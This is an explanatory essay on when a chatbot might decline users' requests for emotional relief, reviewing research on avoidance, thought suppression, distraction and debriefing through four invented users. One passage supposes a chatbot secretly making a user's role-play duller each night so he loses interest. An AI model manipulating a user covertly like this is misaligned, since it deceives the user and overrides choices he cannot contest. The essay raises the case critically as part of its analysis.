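# When an AI should decline a user's stated emotional goal in favor of deeper interests

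## What does it mean to ask an AI for relief from a feeling?

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mainly for writing, practical advice and looking things up, but also to change how they feel. They ask for a joke, a kind word, a promise that nothing is wrong, or a story to distract them for an evening. Usually this harms no one, and the chatbot has no reason to refuse. Sometimes, though, the relief helps a person avoid something they need to deal with, such as a debt or a death. The request then conflicts with the person's deeper interests, meaning what is good for them over time. Theories disagree on what determines those interests, but designers still have to decide how a chatbot should respond.

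Four invented users show how much requests for relief vary. A mourner wants trivia on the night after a funeral, the sillier the better. A tenant has asked for the same fantasy role-play every night for three months while letters from his landlord lie unopened. A checker is asking for the twentieth time tonight whether she left the stove on. A drinker is spending the weekend drunk to feel nothing, and he wants company while he does it. We assume that each has mentioned these circumstances in the chat, though real users may well leave them out.

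The trivia, the role-play, the company, and the answer about the stove are all means to a change in feeling. A user's stated emotional goal is the change they ask the AI to help bring about. A user who writes "Make me stop thinking about it" states that goal outright. The checker's goal is harder to recognize because her question appears to be about a kitchen appliance.

### Kinds of relief

Psychologists use "emotion regulation" to mean anything a person does to change which feelings they have, when they have them, or how strongly. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (Liu and Ishfaq, 2026) summarises a leading account of it, the psychologist James Gross's process model, which lists five points where a person can step in: choosing which situations to enter, changing a situation from inside, turning attention elsewhere, thinking about the matter differently, and acting on the emotional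 response itself after it arises. People also do much of this through each other, by seeking out someone who will calm them or cheer them up, and a chatbot can now fill that role.

Requests for relief come in roughly six types, which Gross's model helps to tell apart. The mourner wants distraction, which moves attention from a distressing matter to something else, for a short or a long time. Comfort is sympathy for the feeling while the person's attention stays on the painful matter. Someone who asks for reassurance wants to think differently about a danger by becoming certain that what they fear isn't true. Reassurance seeking is asking for that certainty repeatedly, as the checker does. Escapism is taking up an activity or an imagined world to get away from one's own life or thoughts, as the tenant does through role-play. Numbing dulls feeling in general, through substances, constant stimulation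 or withdrawal. The drinker does this with alcohol and asks the chatbot only to keep him company. Finally, a user may want practical help avoiding a situation, such as a polite text to get out of a dinner or an excuse for missing a medical appointment.

The types overlap, and one conversation can include several. Liu and Ishfaq note that chatbot users move among venting, reflection, companionship and practical problem-solving. The type of request also does not determine whether it does harm. The mourner and the tenant both want distraction, but the tenant has been avoiding a pile of letters for three months. Psychologists define experiential avoidance as trying to escape or control unwanted feelings even though doing so causes harm, and a single message seldom contains enough information to show that harm.

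People sought relief from their feelings before chatbots existed, and many still do so by other means. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when lonely. A chatbot adds an answer fitted to the request, at any hour and without getting tired. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions about why people take their troubles to AI, found that users value its constant availability, anonymity and lack of judgement, and the fact that they aren't burdening another person. These advantages are real, but they also remove a check that human company provides without trying. A friend would probably have asked the tenant about the letters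 by the second week, even if only because they were tired of hearing the story.

The psychotherapist Kelly Ziemer makes a similar point in Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear*. She says people often turn to AI because they don't feel up to a hard conversation, and that always getting immediate answers may weaken their ability to tolerate not knowing. This is a clinician's concern rather than a research finding, but it fits the checker's evening fairly well.

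### Between going along and declining

A chatbot has at least five ways to respond to such a request. In order of intrusiveness, which here means how far the response departs from what the user asked for and puts another judgement in place of the user's own, they are:

1. Go along. The chatbot gives the relief requested, without comment or question. The mourner gets her trivia.
2. Go along and add a remark. The tenant gets tonight's chapter, and at the end a sentence saying that the letters might be worth a look tomorrow.
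3. Ask a question first. Before the chapter begins, the chatbot asks the tenant what he thinks the letters are about.
4. Give part of the relief, or offer something else. The drinker gets conversation, but no cheering-on of the next bottle. Or the chatbot redirects him, which means steering him towards another aim, activity or source of help, perhaps a friend who could come round.
5. Decline. The chatbot withholds the relief and says so.

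The last two overlap, since a chatbot can decline in part. For example, it can answer the checker once more and tell her that it will not answer the same question again tonight.

The ranking holds only if the chatbot responds with ordinary tact. A lecture on grief added to the mourner's trivia would intrude on her more than a short, friendly question would. The ranking also has no clear place for a response like making the tenant's story duller each night, without telling him, until he loses interest. He would appear to be getting what he asked for, but he couldn't object to a change he didn't know about.

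An AI asked to relieve a feeling can do something other than comply or refuse, though people who debate these cases often consider only those two options. Suppose a user has asked a chatbot twenty times whether her stove is off. If the chatbot tells her that it is, it is guessing, because it cannot see her kitchen. If it says that it cannot discuss the matter, it leaves her alone with the fear and perhaps with the impression that she was wrong to ask. It could instead say truthfully that it has no way of knowing, point out that she has asked twenty times, and ask whether the earlier answers helped for long, which would give her something new to think about.

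The binary also leaves out the fact that the chatbot makes this choice again every night. It can go along with the tenant on the first night without having to do so on the ninetieth. It might play the story without comment for a week, mention the letters in the second week, and in the third suggest opening one envelope before the story starts. Nearly all of those nights look harmless individually, so a chatbot can judge each reply correctly and still miss the problem, at least if it retains nothing from one night to the next.

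An AI can give the more intrusive responses in nearly every case. It is a separate question whether doing so is paternalistic, in the sense of replacing the user's judgement with its own for the user's good.

### How many people ask

Researchers have counted people who use chatbots for "companionship", "emotional support" or "mental health advice", which are somewhat different groups of people, but nobody seems to have counted requests for relief specifically.

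The broadest recent figure for American adults comes from Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), which found that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. These interactions include confiding, seeking advice on important life issues, and role-playing romantic or other situations. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아""…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026) reports that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,000 adults for the survey in May 2026 and drew from them a representative sample of 1,000 regular AI users. Half of those who use chatbots in this way said the conversations make them feel better when they are stressed or upset, which is about as close as any of these surveys comes to measuring relief.

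The figure is lower when the question is narrower. In a survey of 1,343 US adults by KFF, a health-policy research organisation, 16% had used AI for mental health or emotional wellbeing. The survey was conducted online and by telephone in February and March 2026 and is cited in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, a review by Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026). The share is higher among people who already use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of Americans aged 18 to 49, found the highest rate of frequent use. About a third of respondents discussed mental health concerns with AI more than once a week, and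 5.5% regularly spent hours doing so. They were recruited from a commercial online panel rather than a random sample, so the results can't be generalised to the whole country.

Bodner and colleagues examined why estimates range from 3% to 70% of AI users. One reason is that many surveys define "mental health" or "companionship" vaguely or differently from one another. Another is that researchers often do not know who is answering. The mean was 19% in the five polls that verified respondents' identity and 35.8% in the fourteen that did not verify it or did not report whether they had. The review also cites research suggesting that AI bots may produce 30 to 50% of responses in such online surveys. The review's pooled estimate is 27% of AI users. Elon University's figure is also 27%, but the match is a coincidence because that figure is a share of everyone online.

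*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful American survey of young people on this subject. In November 2025, the team invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21 from a panel that the research organisation RAND recruits through random samples of households, and 1,009 responded. The survey asked whether they had ever sought a chatbot's advice about their mental health when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. After weighting, 19.2% said yes, up from 13.1% in the team's previous survey, which used slightly different wording. Of those who said yes, 42.8% sought such advice at least monthly and 63.3% had told no one about it.

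Gallup surveyed slightly older respondents and asked broader questions. It found that 68% had asked AI for advice of any kind and 33% had used it as a companion. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports a figure of four in five teenagers. That measure is even broader and can't be compared with the others, because it combines homework with emotional support.

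The widest gap is between two surveys of British teenagers. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.7% of 24,132 pupils, most aged 11 to 18, had used AI for mental health support in the past year. Their schools took part between February and May 2025. In the Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support*, a survey of nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, the share was 25%. Age explains some of this, since more than half of the school sample was aged 11 to 14. Okechukwu and colleagues also point to the framing of their questionnaire. Most surveys ask what people use AI for and list support among the uses. Theirs asked where pupils had gone for mental health support, and listed AI beside information websites and specialist services.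 Pupils who had complained to ChatGPT about their problems may not have thought of that as accessing support.

The most reliable estimates are that about a sixth of American adults and a fifth of young Americans answer yes to questions about AI use that mention mental health or low mood. The mourner would probably answer no to all such questions, because she thinks she was asking for trivia.

Distressed people are over-represented among those who ask an AI for relief. Gawel reports that almost half of generative-AI users in severe psychological distress do so. In the English school sample, pupils who were often lonely had about 1.6 times the odds of using AI for support, after adjustment for other characteristics. Gallup also found more loneliness among young people with AI companions, but could not tell which came first. Either way, a chatbot's designers cannot assume that someone asking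 for relief is a typical user who is briefly upset.

### Conversations that began as something else

Counts of conversations give far smaller figures than counts of people. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report that around 25% of US users have turned to AI for emotional support, and that about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude involve it. Both figures can be right. Suppose four people each have a hundred conversations a month, and only one of them seeks emotional support, in twelve of hers. A survey would find one user in four, while a count of conversations would find 12 in 400, or 3%. The figures also depend on how the categories are defined. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, cite one analysis in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT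 conversations, and another in which users sought personal guidance, a category that includes health and wellness, in roughly 6% of Claude conversations.

Shi and colleagues argue that much of this support arises by accident. A worker asks for help with a tense email and starts to vent about the colleague who will receive it. Someone drafting an apology to a partner reveals how guilty he feels, and a patient preparing questions for a doctor turns out to be frightened. The chatbot's reply may then soothe a person who came for help with writing. Their evidence includes an analysis of a Reddit community devoted to AI companions, where many members had not set out to find one. People who post in such a forum are not typical users, but the examples are believable and consistent with the low share of openly emotional conversations.

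If this is right, many users never state an emotional goal. The tenant might have started by asking about his household budget and moved on to the story when the sums came out badly. A chatbot that checked for avoidance only when users asked for comfort would miss him. A rule that covered only apps sold as companions would miss him too.

### Suicidal emergencies

A user who may be about to attempt suicide presents a different problem. Weighing what the tenant wants tonight against what is good for him over the year assumes that he will live through the year, and that a chatbot that misjudges one evening can do better the next. In an emergency, the harm is near and irreversible, and the urgent task is to keep the person alive and bring in people who can reach them. California's Senate Bill 243, an October 2025 law on companion chatbots, reflects a similar distinction. Shi and colleagues point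 out that it addresses acute harms that could occur within a given interaction, whereas they are concerned with changes that build up over many.

Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* describes a British survey in which 21% of those who had used chatbots for their mental health said they received useful information on managing suicidal thoughts. However, 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide, and 9% said the exchange had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. These are users' own accounts and cannot establish what the chatbot caused, but they suggest that a chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would fail some people it now helps.

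An AI cannot always tell from a chat whether a user wants relief from a feeling or wants to die. A drinker who wants to feel nothing for a weekend might use much the same words as one who wants to die, so asking him plainly which he means is worth the intrusion.

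## Does avoiding painful feelings make them worse?

The main reason to worry about the tenant's nightly role-play comes from clinical psychology, where many therapists hold that people who keep escaping a painful feeling end up worse off. The evidence that pushing a feeling away makes it return stronger is weak, at least in healthy people. But avoidance can do harm without a rebound, because the person may never learn anything that would change the feeling, and the problem behind it may grow in the meantime. A long pattern of avoidance is therefore reasonable to worry about, but this gives a chatbot little reason to refuse one request for distraction.

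### What counts as avoidance

Researchers often start from the definition of experiential avoidance in *Experiential Avoidance and Behavioral Disorders* (Hayes, Wilson and colleagues, 1996). It covers anyone who is unwilling to stay in contact with particular emotions, thoughts, memories or bodily sensations and takes steps to change how often they occur, what form they take, or the situations that bring them on. Leaving a party because of panic counts, and so does turning down the invitation to prevent it. Unlike the short definition of experiential avoidance, this one does not include the harm it does.

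The function of an act matters here. Psychiatric manuals mostly sort patients by their symptoms, but Hayes and colleagues wanted to sort them by what keeps the symptoms going. They point out that a person who drinks to suppress anxiety may be an alcoholic, and a person who hides for the same reason may be an agoraphobic. The same act can also serve different purposes. An evening of role-play may be rest for a nurse after a long shift and avoidance for the tenant.

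On its own, this definition would cover anyone who takes a bath to unwind. Hayes and colleagues accept that seeking relaxation or avoiding physical pain is harmless in many cases, and they limit their analysis to avoidance that persists "even when it is costly, useless, or life distorting". Judging whether avoidance is a problem therefore requires knowing its effects as well as the person's motive.

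It is hard to tell avoidance from healthy coping in a few lines of text. The *Coding Manual for EA, DA, and BA*, a set of rules for labelling avoidance in online forum posts, tells annotators to give more weight to the writer's attitude to a feeling than to what the writer does. Someone who feels bad and takes a walk to think more clearly is regulating an emotion, while someone who will do anything not to feel bad is avoiding it. The manual excludes functional, flexible ways of coping, but it also gives "I deliberately think about something else" as an example of avoidance. The mourner could have written that on the night of the funeral, and a reader couldn't tell from it whether her evening of trivia harmed her.

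### How relief can keep a fear going

Hayes and colleagues treat experiential avoidance as a learned habit that persists through negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. The tenant's three months show how this could work.

A tenant feels dread when he sees a letter from his landlord, so he asks the chatbot for the next chapter of the story. Within a few minutes the dread has faded. The next evening he sees the letter again and thinks of the story sooner, because it worked the night before. After some weeks he may start the story as soon as he gets home, before he has felt much dread. He may neglect his letters without ever deciding to. Each night he compares immediate relief with harm that seems far off, and Hayes and colleagues note that immediate consequences influence behaviour much more than distant ones.

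Therapists who use exposure, a treatment in which patients deliberately face what they fear, say that avoidance stops people from checking whether a frightening thought is accurate and from getting used to it, so their reaction to it never weakens (Niczyporuk, 2025, *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*). While the tenant avoids the letters, he can't find out whether they threaten eviction or announce a boiler inspection, or learn that he can bear to read them.

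Unlike a typical phobia, though, the tenant's fear may be partly correct. A person who is afraid of house spiders can learn that nothing bad happens, whereas the tenant may open an envelope and find an eviction notice. He can still learn that reading it is bearable and that he has some options left, but he may have lost weeks in which he could have negotiated or got advice. That delay would have hurt him even if the role-play had cured his dread completely.

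In the last step, the person's life narrows. People who want to avoid a memory may stay away from every situation that could bring it back. Hayes and colleagues observe that they lose something even when this works, because some of those situations were worth having. The tenant might stop collecting his post, then stop answering calls from unknown numbers, then stop inviting people to a flat with a pile of envelopes in the hall. Useful changes also tend to hurt at first, so a person who organises his days around avoiding pain will put them off.

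Hayes and colleagues also apply the argument to grief, using the example of a person who cannot accept a father's death and takes drugs to avoid grieving. The drugs change neither the loss nor the situation, and they write that the healthy thing is to feel what one feels when losses occur. This is weak support for advising against the mourner's trivia, because the example concerns someone who uses drugs to keep grief away and implies nothing about how much a person must feel on the first night.

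People keep avoiding painful feelings, despite the harm it can do, partly because planning ahead works very well on problems in the outside world. People who brush their teeth need fewer fillings, for example, and they naturally try the same approach on their feelings. Adults also teach children to avoid feelings. Hayes and colleagues note that a child who obeys an order to stop crying becomes silent but not necessarily happy.

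### The link with mental illness

Many studies link avoidance with mental illness. *Emotion-regulation strategies across psychopathology* (Aldao, Nolen-Hoeksema and Schweizer, 2010) combined 241 results from 114 studies of how people habitually deal with emotion. It compared six strategies with symptoms of anxiety, depression, eating disorders and substance problems, and the association was medium to large for avoidance and for suppression. *Emotion regulation strategies in depressive and anxiety symptoms in youth* (Schaefer, Tuschen-Caffier and Samson, 2016) combined 35 studies of adolescents, and avoidance was again among the strategies most closely linked to symptoms.

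Aldao and colleagues also found that acceptance, which therapists often recommend in place of avoidance, had only a small to medium association with symptoms, a result they called surprising. Rumination, or going over one's distress again and again, had the largest association. A tenant who gives up the story and lies awake thinking about the letters has in one sense stopped avoiding them, but he may not be any better off.

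Hayes and colleagues cite more specific evidence for the drinker, a 1992 study in which stress was associated with worse alcohol problems only among people who both relied heavily on avoiding emotion and expected alcohol to help. They also cite a review of 1,100 psychotherapy studies, in which clients who were in touch with themselves and open to their feelings did well most consistently.

None of this shows that avoidance causes illness, because people who feel worse have more to avoid. Someone who has panic attacks every day, for example, has more reason to stay at home than someone who has never had one. Likewise, clients who are already recovering may find it easier to be open about their feelings.

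The questionnaire researchers usually use to measure experiential avoidance, the second version of the Acceptance and Action Questionnaire (AAQ-II), is also a problem. One of its statements is roughly that painful memories stand in the way of a fulfilling life. People might agree because they habitually avoid those memories, or simply because they are miserable. The psychologist Martin Wolgast argued in 2014 that the AAQ-II may largely measure distress itself. If he is right, some of the correlation between avoidance and distress exists because both are measured with questions about distress.

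Something similar happened with the most popular questionnaire on thought suppression, the White Bear Suppression Inventory. According to Niczyporuk, some of its items are about trying to get rid of thoughts, and others are about being bothered by unwanted ones. Researchers who scored the two groups of items separately mostly found that having unwanted thoughts predicted symptoms and trying to suppress them did not. In one adolescent sample, higher scores on the suppression items were associated with less generalised anxiety. One researcher did find that the suppression items predicted depressive symptoms in a non-clinical sample, but a high total score may mainly identify people whose thoughts trouble them.

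Studies that follow the same people over time can help show whether avoidance or illness came first, but only if their questionnaire measures avoidance. If the AAQ-II measures distress instead, a high score in spring will predict distress in autumn simply because unhappy people often stay unhappy.

### What therapy trials can show

A better test would be to reduce people's avoidance and see whether they improve. Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which Hayes helped develop, aims to reduce avoidance by teaching people to let painful thoughts and feelings be present while they get on with what they care about. Trials have generally found that ACT helps more than no treatment and about as much as established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

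This supports the theory, but only to a degree, because ACT works on several things at once. *Psychological Flexibility* (2012), a book chapter on the model behind the therapy, presents avoidance as one of six connected problems. The others include inflexible attention, a loss of contact with one's values, and inaction. A patient might recover because the therapist got him to act, with his avoidance falling as a result.

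To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show that avoidance falls before symptoms do. If they measure avoidance with the AAQ-II, Wolgast's objection applies again, because a patient who only feels less distressed would appear to have become less avoidant.

### White bears and rebounds

The popular idea that suppressed thoughts come back stronger comes in large part from a 1987 experiment. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to say aloud whatever came into their heads for five minutes at a time. Half were told first to try not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they did, and then to spend five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order.

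No student suppressed the thought of the bear completely, and students thought of it more than once a minute while trying not to. When they were then allowed to think of it, students who had just suppressed the thought produced about 22 signs of it (bell rings, spoken mentions or both), compared with about 16 for students who began by thinking of it. Wegner and colleagues called this a rebound.

The researchers thought that people who try not to think of something look around for anything else to think about. They consider the light switch, then the table, and each becomes faintly associated with the bear it was supposed to replace, so it later acts as a reminder. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they gave some students a single replacement thought, a red Volkswagen. These students thought of the bear about as often during suppression as the others did, but their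 rebound was much smaller. They showed 21 signs of the thought afterwards, compared with 34 for students who had suppressed it without the car and 15 for those who had not suppressed it first.

The tenant has an absorbing story to think about instead of the letters, which is more like the Volkswagen than the bare instruction to stop thinking about something. So even if the rebound is real, it may apply less to the kind of relief that chatbots usually give.

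The rebound, in which a suppressed thought later returns more often, may not be real, or may be too small to matter. In *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) combined 31 studies that compared people who suppressed a thought with people who concentrated on it. The average rebound was 0.19 standard deviations, which is small by convention. Small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and when the team corrected for this, the rebound was no longer distinguishable from zero. They warn that the correction is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. An earlier meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found a small to moderate rebound that was no larger in people with clinical diagnoses, although few of its studies included any.

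Suppression usually works while people are doing it. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, suppressors had far fewer of the unwanted thoughts than people who were concentrating on them, a difference of 1.38. This is a weak test, because the comparison group was trying to have the thoughts. When participants also had to cope with something else, such as a number to memorise, time pressure or pain, the result reversed, and suppressors had more of the thoughts than the people concentrating on them, by 0.34. An exhausted, frightened person may be in a similar position, but that is a guess from laboratory tasks.

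There is some evidence that trying to banish physical discomfort is a poor way to handle it. Hayes and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which people underwent a painful cold test. Some thought about their room at home, some concentrated on the sensations in their hand, and some tried to eliminate all thoughts of pain. Discomfort faded most slowly for those who tried to eliminate thoughts of pain, and they later rated a harmless vibration as more unpleasant than the others did. Those who concentrated on the sensations recovered fastest.

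Suppression looks more effective in experiments that use the think/no-think task. People learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and have to stop the second from coming to mind. On a later test, they tend to remember the suppressed words less well than learned words they were never asked to recall or suppress. Niczyporuk judges this effect more reliable than the rebound. She cites two meta-analyses that found a small to moderate effect in healthy people, though one of them found no reliable effect across people with mental disorders or milder symptoms.

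The newest findings are mixed. *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (2025), another meta-analysis, found the forgetting effect and reports that it is larger for personal memories or worries about the future than for words or pictures. But several studies failed to find it, including a preregistered replication by Wiechert (2023), *Suppression-induced forgetting*. In *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, But Retrieval Practice Speeds up*, Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026) found that suppression did not make people slower to recall the words either. They suggest that online testing, vague instructions or insensitive measures may explain some of the failures to find an effect.

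### Training people to suppress their fears

If suppression were generally harmful, people who practised it on their own fears would get worse. Mamat and Anderson (2023) tested this in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*. They trained 120 adults from 16 countries by video call during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each participant listed events they feared might happen within two years, along with hopes and neutral events, and chose a reminder word for each.

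Over three days, participants saw the reminder for four seconds at a time. They had to recognise the event and then stop themselves from imagining it, 36 times for each event. Sixty-one people did this with fears, and a control group of 59 did it with neutral events.

There was no rebound. Immediately after the training, people remembered fewer details of the events they had suppressed than of comparable events they had left alone, and the suppressed fears seemed less vivid and upsetting. Those who had suppressed fears also improved more than the control group on a combined index of depression, anxiety, worry, mood and wellbeing, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

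Three months later, the two groups no longer differed on the index. Among people who had suppressed fears, those who were more anxious before the training had improved more (a correlation of about 0.5), but there was no such relationship in the control group. The 11 people in the fear group who probably had post-traumatic stress disorder also improved, though that is a very small sample.

Niczyporuk knows of no other experiment on how suppressing personally significant thoughts affects mental health, and she says it would be unreasonable to draw strong conclusions from one study. Part of the result has support from a separate laboratory. Nishiyama and Saito (2022), in *Retrieval stopping can reduce distress from aversive memories*, found that people who practised stopping an unpleasant memory were less agitated when they later recalled it.

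A defender of the clinical view could reply that Mamat and Anderson did not train ordinary avoidance. Their participants wrote down their fears, described them, and then looked at a reminder of each one dozens of times. Mamat and Anderson think this repeated contact is part of why the method works, and they link it to the way fears fade when people face what they fear and come to no harm. The tenant, by contrast, uses the story to avoid looking at the envelopes. He would be closer to the training if he put the letters on the table, looked at them, and practised not picturing the eviction.

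The index measured how people felt, not whether they had dealt with what they feared. For many worries, such as a plane crash, this makes no difference because there is nothing to deal with. But someone who stops picturing an unpaid bill may feel calm and still have to pay it.

Some people may also be less able to suppress thoughts than others. People with post-traumatic stress disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder typically try to suppress their intrusive thoughts but keep having them, and Niczyporuk suggests that people who keep failing at suppression may do better not to try it. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, which favours suppression training, grants that the training will not help everyone but argues that the ability can improve with practice. Researchers don't yet know whether poor control over thoughts contributes to these disorders or results from them.

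### One evening and three months

The mourner's request is easy to judge by this evidence, because a chatbot that refused her trivia on the ground that avoidance makes grief worse would be asserting something researchers have not shown. Experiments suggest that moving attention away from a thought usually works for a while, with little or no rebound. Hayes and colleagues, who argue against avoidance, make an exception for avoidance that does no harm. Niczyporuk adds that mistakenly suppressing a thought does less damage when the suppression is temporary, because the person can return to the matter later.

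The same goes for the tenant's first night. By the ninetieth, the case is different, mostly for reasons that don't depend on the disputed questionnaires. He has used the same escape each time to put off a specific task, which probably gets harder the longer he waits. It's uncertain whether the role-play has made his dread stronger, but it has very likely helped him avoid finding out what he owes.

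The drinker's case is harder to classify. One weekend is not a long pattern, but drinking to feel nothing has its own dangers, regardless of how it affects his emotions. It would help to know whether he did the same last weekend.

Even when the pattern is clear, the success of exposure therapy does not justify simply taking the relief away. In exposure, a therapist and a patient plan how the patient will approach the feared thing, and Niczyporuk thinks that people whose thoughts disrupt their lives should do this with a trained clinician. A chatbot's refusal to continue the tenant's story does not bring him closer to opening the letters, since he can watch television instead. If the theory of avoidance is right, opening an envelope would help him, and a refusal helps only if it makes that more likely.

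## When do distraction and escape help?

Distraction is most likely to help when a feeling is intense, the person can do nothing about its cause for the moment, and they return to the matter later. Research on coping, trauma, grief and video games supports parts of this claim, though nobody seems to have tested the whole of it. Some of this research also suggests that getting people to go over a painful event soon after it happens does not protect them and may make some of them worse.

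### Fitting the strategy to the situation

Psychologists tend to class some ways of coping, such as solving problems, as healthy and others, such as avoidance, as unhealthy. Bonanno and Burton (2013), in *Regulatory Flexibility*, call this the "fallacy of uniform efficacy". They argue that the same strategy can help in one situation and hurt in another, so health depends on fitting the strategy to the situation. They call this regulatory flexibility and divide it into three abilities. Context sensitivity means noticing what a situation demands and allows. Repertoire is the range of strategies a person can use. Feedback means monitoring whether a strategy is working and adjusting or dropping it if it isn't.

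Each answer about the stove calms the checker for a few minutes, but then the fear comes back and she asks again.

Whether distraction helps seems to depend a good deal on whether the person can change the situation. Bonanno and Burton describe research by Troy and colleagues on reappraisal, which means rethinking an event to feel differently about it. People who were good at reappraisal were less depressed when they could not control the source of their stress, but more depressed when they could. Troy and colleagues suggest that someone who can change a bad situation may do better to change it than to feel better about it. Distraction is a different strategy, but the same reasoning plausibly applies, which would make it a better choice for the mourner, who cannot undo a death, than for the tenant, who can phone his landlord.

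Other researchers asked a panel to choose the best response to various stressful situations. For a nervous passenger in turbulence, the panel favoured reading a book or writing a letter. For an employee who would learn about layoffs in a few days, it favoured going to a film. But for someone with a treatable cancer, it favoured watching closely for signs of decline. These judgements are sensible, but they are only predictions of what would work, made by ten people choosing between two options.

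Evidence that flexible people fare better is mostly correlational. After a mass shooting on a university campus, for example, students who said they had more ways of managing emotion showed less traumatic stress, but less distressed students may have found it easier to think of strategies. According to *Flexible Emotion Regulation*, the case for flexibility had remained almost entirely theoretical, with a few recent exceptions. The theory also risks becoming circular. If a strategy "fits" whenever things turn out well, no result could count against the theory, so researchers have to decide what fits before they see the outcome.

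### Strong feelings and the choice to look away

The psychologist Gal Sheppes and colleagues showed participants unpleasant pictures, or gave them unpredictable electric stimulation, and let them choose between distraction and reappraisal. According to *Emotion regulation choice*, which reviews these experiments, participants preferred reappraisal when the emotion was mild and mostly preferred distraction when it was intense. They kept to these preferences even when offered large sums to choose the other strategy.

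Sheppes and colleagues think timing explains this. Distraction blocks emotional information early, before the feeling becomes strong. Reappraisal requires a person to take in the event and then rethink its meaning, which is harder when the feeling is already strong. Reappraisal has a long-term advantage, though, because the person may see the event differently the next time it comes to mind.

*Flexible emotion regulatory selection when coping with COVID-19-related threats during quarantine* found the same pattern during the pandemic. Participants read sentences describing milder and more severe threats from the virus, and 65 of 75 chose distraction more often for the severe ones. A newer experiment, *Depletion Effects Reduce the Preference for Distraction (but Not Reappraisal)*, found a weaker version. For intense material, participants who could also simply watch used distraction 46% of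 the time and reappraisal 38% of the time, but the difference was not significant. Intensity is only one influence. Matthews, Webb and colleagues (2021) reviewed 219 studies and identified 18 possible determinants of whether and how people regulate their emotions.

People may prefer a strategy that doesn't help them. *Acting against your own interests* points out that researchers in this field tend to assume people choose what serves them best, although people can be poor judges even of how much they will enjoy ice cream. The preference for distraction seems sound, at least for intense pictures. *Distraction and Expressive Suppression Strategies* describes a study in which distraction reduced participants' arousal more than reappraisal did, both by their own ratings and by a measure of brain activity.

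*Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons of ways to regulate emotion. Distraction improved emotional outcomes by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect, while concentrating on the feeling or its causes worsened them by 0.26. Because these effects offset each other, strategies that involve directing attention had no effect on average. Reappraising the event did slightly better than distraction, at 0.36. An earlier meta-analysis, *On the relative effectiveness of affect regulation strategies* (Hemenover and Augustine, 2009), found larger effects, 0.46 for distraction and 0.65 for reappraisal. The two teams have since argued about methods, but both found that distraction helps and reappraisal helps somewhat more.

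These experiments mostly measure feelings over minutes, in response to things like unpleasant pictures, which require no action afterwards and cause no later problems if ignored. *Emotion regulation strategy usage in a quasi naturalistic context* (2023) makes the related point that such designs often lack features of real-life emotion regulation. The experiments support giving the mourner her trivia, but they can't show how three months of role-play affects the tenant.

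### Trials of talking it through

Psychological debriefing did not work, which suggests that facing a painful event quickly is not generally good for people. It grew out of efforts to maintain soldiers' morale after combat, and civilian services adopted it in the 1980s. A debriefer asks someone who has recently been through a trauma to go over what happened and what they thought and felt, and tells them that such reactions are normal. Supporters hoped this would prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Some British police forces made it compulsory, and so did banks in Britain and Australia.

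In *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* (1997), Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues randomly assigned 133 adults with burns to a single debriefing or no intervention. An assessor interviewed 110 of the patients at three and 13 months without knowing who had been debriefed. At 13 months, 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others.

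However, the debriefed patients happened to have more severe burns and more distress from the start, both of which predicted a worse outcome. Turnbull, Busuttil and Pittman, in *Psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, a letter responding to the trial, argued that this made a fair comparison impossible. They also objected that debriefing was designed for groups, as one part of a longer programme, and that two hours was the minimum for a session. Some patients may still have been going through painful treatment, in which case their trauma was not over.

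Some of these objections are stronger than others. Services were already using debriefing on its own, so it was worth testing that way. Longer sessions in the trial were associated with worse outcomes, though this may be because patients with few problems had little to discuss. The researchers also stopped recruiting when a preliminary analysis suggested harm. This was responsible, but checking results as they accumulate makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect.

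A trial in Oxford offers similar evidence. *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* reports on 106 people admitted to hospital after road accidents, about half of whom had an hour's debriefing, mostly within two days. The debriefer encouraged them to express emotion and stressed that it was better to talk about the accident than to suppress thoughts and feelings. Three years later, the researchers could assess only 61 of the 106. Among those who had the most intrusive thoughts and avoidance at the start, the debriefed patients still had symptoms, while the others had recovered. That comparison included about 17 people, and the debriefed patients among them had worse injuries, although the difference in symptoms largely remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

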